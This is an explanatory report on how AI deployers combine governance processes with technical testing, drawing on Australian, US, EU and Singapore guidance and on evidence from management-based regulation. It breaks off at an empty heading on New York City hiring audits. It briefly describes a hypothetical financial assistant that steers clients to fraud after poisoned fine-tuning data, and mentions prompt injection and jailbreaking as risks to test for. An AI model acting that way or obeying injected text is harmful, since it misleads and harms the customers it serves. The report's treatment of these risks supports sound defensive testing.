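# Governance processes and technical measurement in AI safety for deployers

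## What do "deployer", "process" and "measurement" mean here?

AI safety for deployers is the work an organisation does to try to prevent an AI system it uses from causing harm. Often the organisation has not built all of the system itself. Part of this work is governance, which covers policies, named roles, risk assessments, approvals and the records that go with them. Another part is technical measurement, which means running the system, or watching it run, and recording what it does. Official guides call for both, often on the same page and in overlapping terms, but an organisation can do a lot of one and very little of the other.

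### The supply chain behind one chatbot

An insurer might offer its customers a chatbot for claims. A customer writes that a pipe has burst and asks whether the policy covers the kitchen floor. The insurer's software runs the message through a filter and searches the policy documents for the relevant clauses. It then sends the message, the clauses and a page of standing instructions (the system prompt) to a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text. The model runs on another company's computers, and the insurer's software reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model returns a draft, a second filter checks it, and the customer reads the answer. The chatbot can also open a claim in the insurer's records.

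Australia's National AI Centre distinguishes three roles in building and using AI systems in its *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025). A model developer prepares training data and trains, fine-tunes and tests the model. It normally also controls the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A system developer combines a model with other components, such as knowledge bases, filters, user interfaces and tools. A deployer uses the system to provide a product or service inside or outside its own business.

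The company that trained and hosts the language model is the model developer. The insurer is the deployer, and because its own engineers wrote the software around the model, it is also the system developer. If it had bought the chatbot ready-made from a claims-software firm, that firm would be the system developer, and the insurer would know much less about its own product. For example, it would have to ask the firm what the system prompt contains. The National AI Centre notes that one organisation may hold several of these roles, and that whether an activity counts as deployment or development may depend on the amount of customisation.

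The EU's AI Act defines these roles differently. According to *Zooming in on AI*, a JD Supra commentary on the Act, a provider develops an AI system to market it or put it into service under its own name or trademark, while a deployer operates a system professionally under its own authority. An insurer that builds and runs its own chatbot fits both definitions.

A deployer can also become a provider later. The amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page lists three ways this can happen, all involving "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for sensitive uses such as recruitment. A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose. Under this article, then, putting the insurer's logo on a bought-in chatbot changes the insurer's role only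 if the chatbot is high-risk.

The change of purpose is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it can happen without any technical work on the model. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) describes a company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system by licensing a general-purpose system and using it through an API to rank job applicants by their CVs. The insurer would also become a provider if its personnel department built such a tool on the claims model. Schnurr finds it far less clear whether a company becomes a provider when staff rank candidates by hand and use a general assistant only to summarise the CVs. The high-risk rules apply only from late 2027 or 2028, so firms have some time to work this out.

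Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, seldom makes a firm the provider of a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models sets the threshold at more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. An insurer that fine-tunes a large model on a few thousand old claims letters will use far less than that. A much smaller change may make a firm the provider of a high-risk system. In another of Schnurr's cases, a retailer buys a tool for screening job applications, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, adds video analysis and starts using it for promotions as well. Schnurr considers this a likely substantial modification, and treats routine retraining on the past year's applications as a doubtful case.

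So a company's legal label can differ from its practical role. The National AI Centre counts fine-tuning as a model developer's activity. That view is more useful for safety, because an insurer that has fine-tuned a model is running something slightly different from what the original developer tested.

### Model and system

The language model is only one part of what the customer meets. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, compares the model to an engine and the system to the complete product around it. The same weakness looks different in each. A model's tendency to make things up may appear as a false historical fact when someone tests the model alone. In a customer-service chatbot it may appear as an invented refund policy, and a system that can act for itself may issue the wrong refund. For the insurer, the equivalent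 would be an exclusion clause that no policy contains.

This is why a good score for the model does not settle whether the chatbot is fit for use. Singapore AISI argues that a model near the top of a public leaderboard may still fail once a firm has combined it with its own data, filters, document search and long conversations. This argument is based on how systems work, not on an experiment, but it is hard to dispute because no public leaderboard has questions about this insurer's flood exclusions. In *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, tells developers how to test their models and adds that the firms building applications still need to evaluate their own uses.

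The application also depends on the model, and careful work on the application cannot guarantee that the model is sound. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Clients would see the same bad advice whatever the cause. The fault could be in the model, because someone poisoned the fine-tuning data or the developer updated the model. It could also be in the application, because of a corrupted entry in the document store or a weak check on the transaction tool. Prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text that it reads as data, would involve both layers.

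### Process controls and measurements

A process control is a rule about who does, decides, approves or records something. Its output is a decision or a document. A measurement is a test or observation of the system, with a result that could have been different.

Published definitions are often wider. The National AI Centre's definition of measurement includes any quantitative or qualitative technique for analysing, assessing or monitoring a system's performance, risks and impacts. A meeting at which managers rate the chatbot's risks as low, medium or high might well qualify, even if none of them has used the chatbot. The centre's definition of "evaluation" likewise covers assessment with or without running the system. Its definition of "testing" is much closer to the narrow sense of measurement, because it requires someone to run the model or system on selected cases. The narrow sense also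 includes observing the system in everyday use.

Most activities can be sorted into process and measurement by asking whether their output depends on how the system behaves. When an engineer tests a chatbot, bad answers show up in the score, so the test is measurement. Appointing an accountable person is process, because the board's minutes read the same whether the chatbot is good or terrible. Six things the insurer might do are sorted this way below.

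| Activity | Output | Could it be complete and in order while the chatbot misleads customers? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing an accountable person | A name and a mandate | Yes | Process control |
| Writing an impact assessment | A document about possible effects on people | Yes | Process control |
| Setting a threshold | A number or a rule | Yes | Process control |
| Running 300 test questions | A count of right and wrong answers | Only if the questions or the scoring miss the fault | Measurement |
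| Counting staff overrides | A rate over time | Only if staff fail to notice the errors | Measurement |
| Filing the vendor's system card | A document in a folder | Yes | Process control |

The impact assessment is included because it is a forecast, though this may be surprising given that it is about the system and may take weeks of expert work. It is still a forecast even if it correctly predicts that the chatbot will wrongly tell some customers they have no cover. The National AI Centre also says that such assessments do not usually include detailed analysis of likelihood. If the insurer's staff attach trial results, those results are a measurement, but the rest of the assessment is still a forecast.

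An override happens when a claims handler rejects or corrects what the chatbot proposed. The number of overrides can rise or fall, so it qualifies as a measurement, but it measures the chatbot and the handlers together. An override rate of one per cent may mean that the proposals are good or that the handlers are not reading them carefully.

The insurer needs a threshold to act on its evidence about the chatbot, although setting one produces no evidence. Suppose the chatbot answers 291 of the 300 questions correctly. The insurer can't tell from that score alone whether to launch. Someone has to decide what is good enough before the results come in, or they will be tempted to set the threshold to match the score. Where no standard exists, Singapore AISI suggests two ways of doing this. One is to list failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, which for the insurer could include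 denying cover that the policy grants. The other is to compare the system with something familiar: its previous version, a similar product or the people who do the job now.

The two kinds of work therefore alternate in practice. The National AI Centre asks organisations to define acceptance criteria, test against them, and then obtain documented authorisation from the accountable person based on the results. Only the testing can reveal that the chatbot is wrong about burst pipes. The accountable person then decides whether that error keeps it off the website.

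Some safety work is neither process nor measurement. For example, a filter that checks a chatbot's answers is software, and so part of the system. A rule that every chatbot must have such a filter is a process control, and counting the bad answers the filter lets through is measurement.

Schnurr's hypothetical medical example shows how performance can get worse even when everyone follows the rules. A hospital uses several AI systems from different vendors. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and another monitors them on the ward afterwards, with alarm thresholds that depend on the first system's score. The first vendor recalibrates its product on newer patients, under a change plan it had declared in advance, and accuracy improves for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores unlike those its makers validated it on, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody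 has changed it. To find the fault, the hospital would have to check the ward alarms against what happened to the patients.

### What the deployer has to be told

A third kind of activity is obtaining developer-supplied information, meaning facts about a model that the deployer can learn only from the developer. The insurer can ask its chatbot many questions and still not know what text the model was trained on, which safety tests it failed during development, or whether the developer plans to replace it.

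*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts such information into training data, deployment configurations, internal evaluations and safety mitigations. The list was meant for outside evaluators of the most advanced models and needs one adjustment for deployers. Deployment configurations include the system prompt and the tools that the model can use. The insurer already knows these if it built the chatbot, but must ask about them if it did not. What counts as developer-supplied information therefore depends partly on a firm's place in the chain.

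The information also varies widely in depth. A developer might offer a bare assertion about its internal tests, a description of the method with sample sizes and confidence intervals, or the full reports with transcripts. A system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and known limits, usually falls somewhere between these extremes. It may contain careful measurements by the developer, which the insurer can read, question and compare with its own results. The insurer usually cannot repeat them under the same conditions, however, so it has to treat them as testimony. Filing the card is a process step, and the insurer could complete it without anyone reading the card's contents.

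### Levels of access

Which measurements an organisation can make itself, and which it must request, depend on its level of access to the system. Six levels cover most situations.

- Finished product: the evaluator types into the chatbot as a customer would and reads the replies.
- Programming interface: the evaluator's own software sends inputs to the model or system, in bulk if need be, and collects the outputs.
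- Application logs and components: the evaluator can see the system prompt, search results, filter decisions and tool calls behind an answer, and can run these parts separately.
- Open weights: the evaluator can download the model and then run, inspect and fine-tune it, usually without seeing the training data.
- Full internal access: the evaluator can work with the developer's own weights, the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), its training process and versions without safeguards.
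- Documents and staff: the evaluator can read training records, source code and internal test reports, and can question the people who wrote them.

The finished product and the programming interface both give black-box access, which means that a customer can only send inputs and read outputs. Many commercial models offer customers no other access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "closed-weight" for models that outsiders can reach only in this way. Black-box access is still useful, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents it as the minimum that any audit should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being examined. Open weights and full internal access are forms of model-level access, which allows further kinds of test.

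Access to documents and staff should be classified separately from access to the model's workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction and calls the first kind "outside-the-box" access. Charnock and colleagues similarly distinguish model information from model access. For example, an auditor might have the weights but no information about the training data, while a large customer might receive a confidential test report without having access to the weights.

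An organisation can have different levels of access to different parts of a system. The insurer can open every component of the application it wrote, but has only black-box access to the model at its centre. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this position "grey-box" access and regard it as the most common in practice. The organisation has logs, prompts, document stores and tool records, but no weights or training data. Casper and colleagues use the same term for a limited view inside the model itself, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. A deployer whose contract promises grey-box access should check which meaning applies.

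## What do the main rules and guides ask deployers to do, and how much of it is measurement?

The official texts mostly call for process. A deployer that follows them will appoint people, assess risks, write down criteria and keep records. It will also have to test and monitor its systems, but the texts usually cover that work more briefly and seldom explain how to do it. They also list facts that a deployer has to request from a developer.

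### One testing practice, item by item

The National AI Centre divides its guidance into six practices, which cover accountability, impacts, risk management, information sharing, testing and monitoring, and human control. The fifth is the most likely to involve measurement. Its first part, 5.1, covers testing before launch and has five items. The second item takes up two rows in the table below because each of its two sentences contains a different recommendation.

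| Item | What the organisation does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1 | Sets up oversight to approve test methods and results, and to monitor the system after launch | Process control |
| 5.1.2, first sentence | Defines acceptance criteria and test methods that suit the intended use, context and risks | Process control |
| 5.1.2, second sentence | Tests the system | Measurement |
| 5.1.3 | Documents the tests and outcomes for audit and oversight | Process control |
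| 5.1.4 | Requests test methods and results from upstream providers and compares them with its own criteria | Developer-supplied information, then a process control |
| 5.1.5 | Obtains a documented authorisation, with reasons, from the accountable person | Process control |

Only the second sentence of item 5.1.2, "Conduct pre-deployment testing," requires anyone to run the system. Item 5.1.1 mentions monitoring but calls only for a mechanism to oversee it.

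Two insurers could both complete all five items, yet one could know far more about its chatbot than the other. At the first, an engineer writes 20 easy questions in an afternoon. At the second, claims handlers write 2,000 questions based on past claims, including awkward ones about lapsed policies and slow leaks. Both firms set criteria, run a test, record the results and obtain a signature, so an auditor who ticks off the items would pass both. A stricter auditor could object that the test has to reflect the system's intended use and risks, and that 20 easy questions do not. But that auditor would have to rely on their own judgement, because practice 5.1 does not specify a number of questions, a scoring method or a minimum score.

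Item 5.1.4 applies when someone upstream has already tested the model or system. The insurer asks the model developer for its test methods and results, then checks whether they fit the insurer's own acceptance criteria. Often they will not, because a developer's general tests are unlikely to cover burst pipes, and the insurer has to run its own tests. The item has no fallback if the developer declines to answer.

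For the period after launch, practice 5.2 calls for a monitoring system that tracks performance metrics relevant to the organisation's identified risks. Tracking them is measurement, though the organisation chooses the metrics. Some other items could be met with or without measurement. Under practice 3, for example, an organisation reassesses its risks after putting controls in place, to verify that the controls work. The insurer could do this by sending 500 bad answers through its new filter and counting how many get past, or by discussing the filter at another meeting.

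The centre also asks each organisation to keep a register of its AI systems. Each entry should include the acceptance criteria, the test results, and the model's data sets and their sources. The insurer can fill in its own criteria and results, but if it rents the model, it can describe the training data only as far as the developer has disclosed it.

### Who does which part

The guidance addresses developers and deployers together, so the centre tags items that are particularly relevant to one group. The tags are "DEV" for developers, "DEP" for deployers, and "GPAI DEV" for developers of general-purpose AI, such as large language models. Many items, including all five in practice 5.1, have no tag and apply to both developers and deployers.

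The tags matter most in item 5.3.1, which calls for safety evaluations that grow with a model's capabilities, such as tests for offensive hacking ability and for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The item is tagged GPAI DEV, which makes it a task for the company that trained the general-purpose model. An insurer that missed the tag might think it had to test whether its claims chatbot could help someone build a weapon. It makes sense for the developer to do this testing because it can test the model once for all its customers and usually has better access and more specialised staff.

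The same item includes jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's safeguards. The division is less clear here, because the insurer's system prompt, filters and tools all affect whether such an attack succeeds, and the model developer has not seen them. The insurer therefore has good reason to try some attacks on its own chatbot, whatever the item's tag.

Another DEV item, 4.2.6, is the counterpart of the request in 5.1.4 and asks developers to test their systems' capabilities and limitations and give deployers the results before deployment. Item 4.3.2 lists what else developers should share, including known limitations, test methods, audit findings and a description of the data. They should share "as much of the following information as possible" while protecting commercially sensitive material, so a developer could withhold much of it and still claim to have followed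 the guidance.

Under item 4.3.3, tagged DEP, information goes the other way, with deployers reporting faults, failures, incidents and unwanted bias to upstream developers. The insurer might report that the model keeps confusing "escape of water" with "flood", two terms that can lead to different cover. The developer is unlikely to find this on its own. But the insurer has to notice the error before reporting it, so a reporting duty achieves little in a firm that does not check its chatbot's answers.

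### Frameworks for the whole organisation

The National AI Centre aligned its guidance with two widely used frameworks, one American and one international. The American one, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies, roles and training. Map establishes what a system is for and whom it may affect, and Manage covers decisions about which risks to treat and how. These three are mainly process, so most of the measurement falls under Measure.

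Even there, much of the work does not involve running the system. myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.3*, a page on a compliance website, reproduces one item, under which an organisation measures performance in conditions similar to those of deployment. NIST attaches nine suggested actions, and three of them clearly require someone to run or observe the system:

- testing it in conditions that nobody has optimised;
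- measuring it before launch in realistic scenarios;
- recording figures such as false positive and false negative rates against ground truth, meaning the correct answers or real outcomes.

The other six include consulting affected communities, keeping a diverse team and measuring the competence of staff. Staff competence is useful to know, but a competent team may still deploy a chatbot that works badly. Some of the technical figures don't suit a deployer either. For example, NIST lists training time, which an insurer that rents its model cannot observe.

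NIST includes so much consultation because tests on fixed data sets can only predict harm from an approximation of how people will use a system. It also wants direct information about what happens to the people affected. For example, a set of tidy test questions will not show the insurer that customers standing in a flooded kitchen type half-sentences on their phones. Talking to customers could reveal this, but to find out how often those half-sentences lead to wrong answers, the insurer would have to observe the live system, which NIST covers in a separate report, AI 800-4.

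The same item includes questions for organisations to answer in their records, such as how much drift from baseline performance is acceptable. Drift is a change over time that alters how well a system works. NIST gives no figure and could hardly give one for every system, so the insurer has to decide for itself whether a fall from 97 to 94 per cent correct is acceptable.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an "AI management system". Drawing on the standard, the National AI Centre defines this as an organisation's overall governance framework for AI, including its policies, objectives, processes, roles and planning. An organisation can hire an outside body to audit and certify this framework.

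The certificate attests that the management system met the standard's requirements, within a stated scope, when the auditors examined it. It does not cover whether any particular chatbot gives correct answers or has an error rate below some limit. The auditors may have looked at test reports, but they were judging how the organisation manages AI.

A certificate can still be useful to a buyer. If a claims-software firm shows one to an insurer, the insurer can reasonably expect that someone at the firm is responsible for testing and that records exist. The insurer should then ask whether the certificate covers the product on offer and request that product's test results.

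### The EU's division of duties

The EU's AI Act is binding law and divides the work between providers and deployers more firmly than the voluntary guides do. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

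A chatbot that answers questions about burst pipes does not clearly belong in any Annex III category. The annex's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Suppose the insurer also sells life insurance and buys a tool that sets premiums from applicants' medical histories. The vendor is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. The table lists the main duties of each, using the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

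| Matter | The provider | The deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Achieves an "appropriate" level and declares it, with the metrics, in the instructions for use | Uses the system according to the instructions |
| Groups of people | Reports performance for specific groups, when appropriate | Assesses the risks to affected groups, if Article 27 applies |
| Input data | Specifies what the system needs, when appropriate | Ensures that the data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
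| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Assigns people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Operation | Builds in logging and, where relevant, explains how to use the logs | Monitors the system, keeps the logs for at least six months and reports risks and serious incidents |
| Change | Describes any changes it had planned at the first conformity assessment | Updates its impact assessment when the facts in it change |

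The accuracy row shows the largest difference. Under Articles 13 and 15, the vendor has to tell the insurer the accuracy level against which it tested the system and describe known circumstances that could affect that level. Articles 26 and 27 do not require the insurer to test accuracy before launch. If the vendor tested the system on applicants under 50 and most of the insurer's applicants are over 60, the insurer could follow the instructions and still not know how accurate the system is for its own applicants.

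The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises deployers' duties in plain language, beginning with following the instructions, providing competent oversight and monitoring the system's operation. Monitoring is the closest of these to measurement, but Article 26 itself specifies no metric or frequency. The deployer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the quality of the monitoring depends partly on what the provider wrote. A deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

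The monitoring duty may be weaker still for the insurer. Under Article 26, financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfil this duty by complying with those rules. Such an insurer could therefore meet its clearest measurement duty under the Act by following a process. Any check of the premiums against real outcomes would then depend on the financial rules and the insurer's own policies.

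The duty on input data is harder to classify. To fulfil it, the insurer might compare its applicants' ages and medical conditions with those the vendor designed the tool for. This is a technical check with an uncertain result, but it would describe only the data. The insurer would still need to run the tool to learn whether its prices were right.

Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They include public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing. The insurer would have to describe:

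- how it will use the tool;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- who is likely to be affected;
- what harm they might suffer;
- how people will oversee the tool;
- what it will do if things go wrong.

The deployer then notifies the authorities of the results. As with other impact assessments, the deployer can complete every part without running the tool. The Act also provides for a questionnaire template, and the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines with such a template among the Commission's plans for 2026.

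The Omnibus made it easier for deployers to measure bias. To find out whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently, a company may need data on ethnicity, which EU law protects especially strictly. The Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with safeguards. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers. The insurer may therefore be able to compare the tool's errors across groups if it can show that using the data is strictly necessary, but the rule does not require it to make the comparison.

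The amendment also relaxed a process duty that extends to deployers of ordinary systems. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development.

Under the amended Article 25, a company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system, for instance by turning a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, can expect help from the original provider. This includes technical documentation, known failure modes and targeted access for testing, where relevant. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The insurer that bought its pricing tool remains a deployer, and Article 13 entitles it only to the instructions for use.

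### Keeping checklists and tests apart

Singapore's AI Verify programme separates governance checks from technical measurement. For traditional AI models, such as one that predicts whether a claim is fraudulent, the AI Verify Foundation offers a process checklist for the company's governance and three technical tests of the model, covering fairness, explainability and robustness. A standardised report presents the results. This separation would make it harder for a company to present a completed checklist as a test result.

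For applications built on large language models, the foundation offers safety and capability benchmarks and automated red teaming, in which software tries to provoke unintended outputs. These are measurements, though some may test only the model. Singapore's separate Starter Kit covers testing whole applications.

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK public bodies, contains more sample figures than the other guides. A team sets targets when planning, such as a maximum error rate, and later compares its results with them. In one example, a model is 92 per cent accurate on data held back from training, against a target of 90 per cent. In another, the model misses 5 per cent of the relevant cases in one group and 9 per cent in another.

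Terms such as "metric", "testing" and "evaluation" can still mislead. One of the UK framework's sample "metrics" is the number of high-risk items in the first risk assessment, which the team records before there is a system to test. For ethical compliance, the framework proposes "checklist-based testing" and review by an ethics panel. It also uses "evaluation" to mean assessing how well a model performs, a narrower sense than the National AI Centre's. A deployer that receives an "evaluation report" should therefore check whether it is based on running the system.

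### Why so much of it is process

General guides have to cover very different systems. The National AI Centre's examples include a bank's loan assessments, a retailer's facial recognition and autonomous forklifts on a construction site. No single error rate would suit all three, because a mistake that annoys a customer in one setting could crush somebody in another. But all three organisations can appoint an accountable person and require a documented sign-off.

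Process rules also last longer. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and it takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). If lawmakers had written a benchmark into the text, models might well have outgrown it by then. A rule that competent people must oversee the system is much less likely to need rewriting.

Auditors can also check a process from its records. An auditor needs the signed document to confirm that the insurer authorised its chatbot. Checking a claim of 97 per cent accuracy is much harder, because the auditor would need the questions, the correct answers, the version of the system and enough expertise to judge the scoring.

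Many organisations also lack the basics. The law firm Maddocks cites the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey in which 78 per cent of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance but only 29 per cent had implemented responsible AI practices. For the rest, a list of roles and records is a place to start and may help them find risks worth testing. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025) reports that participants in a pilot of an impact assessment tool across 21 government agencies said it helped them spot risks that existing arrangements had missed. These self-reports are about identifying risks and do not show that the AI systems behaved any better.

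The main complaint about these texts is that they leave open how to measure. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires appropriate accuracy and directs the European Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Technical standards are supposed to fill in much of the detail, and the Commission has requested specifications for accuracy, robustness and quality management. The standards came late, which the European Union gave as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, along with missing guidance and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

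The first standard to arrive, EN 18286, is a process standard on quality management for providers. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. After EN 18286 appeared, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still listed the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as under development. A comment period on the draft accuracy and robustness standard ended in January 2026, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS).

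Leaving the method open is defensible in a law that covers both exam monitoring and emergency calls, but it leaves deployers with the most technical part of the work. Even a finished accuracy standard would be aimed mainly at providers and would be unlikely to include questions about this insurer's policies. The insurer will still have to choose its own test questions, decide how to score the answers and explain those choices to anyone who reviews them.

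## Does following a process make a deployed AI system safer?

The official guides assume that organisations will make their AI safer by planning, assigning responsibility and keeping records. Researchers have tested similar assumptions in other industries, where planning rules have often reduced harm, though by widely varying amounts. Research on AI has mostly looked at whether organisations follow the rules, which is easier to check than whether their systems behave better as a result.

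### Why regulators ask for plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of rule by whether the regulator steps in when a firm plans, acts or produces results. A technology-based rule specifies which equipment or methods firms must use. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and lets firms decide how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires firms to analyse their own risks and write a plan for dealing with them, and usually to carry it out.

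Performance rules work well when the government can measure results easily, and technology rules suit industries in which most firms operate in much the same way. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules make most sense when neither condition holds, because each firm then knows far more about its own risks than an inspector could. AI fits this description fairly well. Its uses vary as widely as chatbots and forklifts, and a regulator can't easily count the wrong answers an insurer's AI system gives. The theory therefore gives regulators a reason to settle for a plan, but it doesn't excuse the insurer from testing, because the insurer can count those answers itself.

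Food safety is one of the main examples. American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. Rules issued in 1996 require each meat and poultry plant to list its hazards, find the points in production where it can control them, set a limit for each point and check that the limit is met. A plant that cooks chicken might set a minimum temperature and read the thermometer every hour. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) also tests samples for *Salmonella*. The 1996 rules prescribe a process, but they also require plants to choose thresholds and take measurements, which an AI policy or a list of roles may not do.

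Coglianese and Lazer also model a firm's incentives. Planning costs the firm *C*, and carrying out the plan brings it a net payoff *M*, which may be negative. The firm learns *M* only by planning, so it must decide whether to plan based on the expected value, E(*M*). If nobody forces it to plan, the firm does so when E(*M*) is greater than *C*, and then carries out the plan if *M* is greater than zero. These two conditions give four cases.

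| Before planning | After planning | What the regulator has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| E(*M*) is greater than *C* | *M* is positive | Nothing |
| E(*M*) is less than *C* | *M* is positive | Planning |
| E(*M*) is greater than *C* | *M* is negative | Carrying out the plan |
| E(*M*) is less than *C* | *M* is negative | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. They also show how enforcement can discourage firms from looking for problems. Suppose planning has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a change that saves the firm $1 million. E(*M*) is then $100,000, and planning is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning uncovers a hazard that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, E(*M*) falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning. An insurer could reason the same way about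 testing its life insurance pricing tool for bias.

### Evidence from factories and food plants

In 2000 and 2001 the USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations of the planning rules in 44, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet *Salmonella* in the USDA's samples fell by about 10 to 60 per cent from the baseline, depending on the product. Even an incomplete plan may have helped, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have reduced the bacteria over the same years.

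Massachusetts's law on toxic chemicals shows why a comparison group matters. It requires large users to plan how to use less, but not to follow the plan. Toxic emissions in the state fell by 87 per cent between 1990 and 1999, and the state attributed part of the fall to the law. Coglianese and Lazer note that many other New England states had no comparable programme and also did better than the national average.

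Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used a stronger design. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and she followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time to compare those under the laws with those elsewhere. Plants under the laws reduced their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report from an earlier version of her work that plants under the laws reduced toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) more than comparable plants.

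Bennear compared changes across states, so a nationwide shift to cleaner technology would not by itself explain her result. However, the plants reported their own releases, so some of the measured effect could come from changes in reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

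There is also good evidence that a management standard can improve workplace safety. OHSAS 18001 required firms to put certain safety procedures in place but did not set a maximum injury rate. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, 2024) matched certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injury records changed. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

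They also found that the standard attracted workplaces that were already safer than comparable ones. A buyer can therefore expect a certified supplier to be safer on average, but certification itself causes only part of the difference. The same could be true of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

The evidence on environmental management is more mixed. ISO 14001, the international standard in this field, requires a firm to have a management system but not to reach any particular level of environmental performance, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management* explains. Firms that follow it get different results, which Yin and Schmeidler (2009) set out to explain in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*

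Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, some of which had adopted formal environmental management systems because their customers insisted. Managers at these facilities reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, spills and leaks than managers at facilities without such systems, but there was no significant difference in other areas. The improvements were self-reported, and managers who have just installed an expensive system may be inclined to see improvement.

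Voluntary programmes have done worse. Around 300 metal-finishing firms joined a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme that began in 1998. The firms showed large improvements from 1992 onwards, but many of these came before the programme started. The EPA also ran Performance Track, which rewarded firms for good environmental management. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, the agency never showed that Performance Track members had better environmental outcomes than other facilities.

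The firms' reasons for adopting a system may explain some of this variation. Participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise suggested that planning helps when it gives managers information they would not otherwise have collected. One, who had advised companies on environmental management, thought that companies that wanted to manage themselves well got better results than those acting under pressure. Another suspected that firms' motives drove improvement and that formal systems were only a by-product of those motives. If so, an insurer could copy a careful competitor's AI policy word for word and gain little from it.

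### When an audit checks only the paperwork

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made the best-known objection to relying on audited processes. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems are meant to control, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. The result can be a ritual that reassures people even though nobody has examined the work.

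Coglianese and Lazer report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could inspect fish processors only once a year, and usually examined one product line. The line was not running on about half of these visits, so the inspector could only read the firm's records. A firm has little reason to record a hazard that an inspector would never find. An auditor who reviews an insurer's AI register but never asks the chatbot a question has much the same problem.

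Measurement, like process, can be useless if nobody has to act on it. A test that reveals wrong answers doesn't help the insurer's customers unless someone is responsible for the result, has a threshold to judge it by and can take the chatbot offline. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology described measurement as a tool for making decisions.

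### New York City's hiring audits

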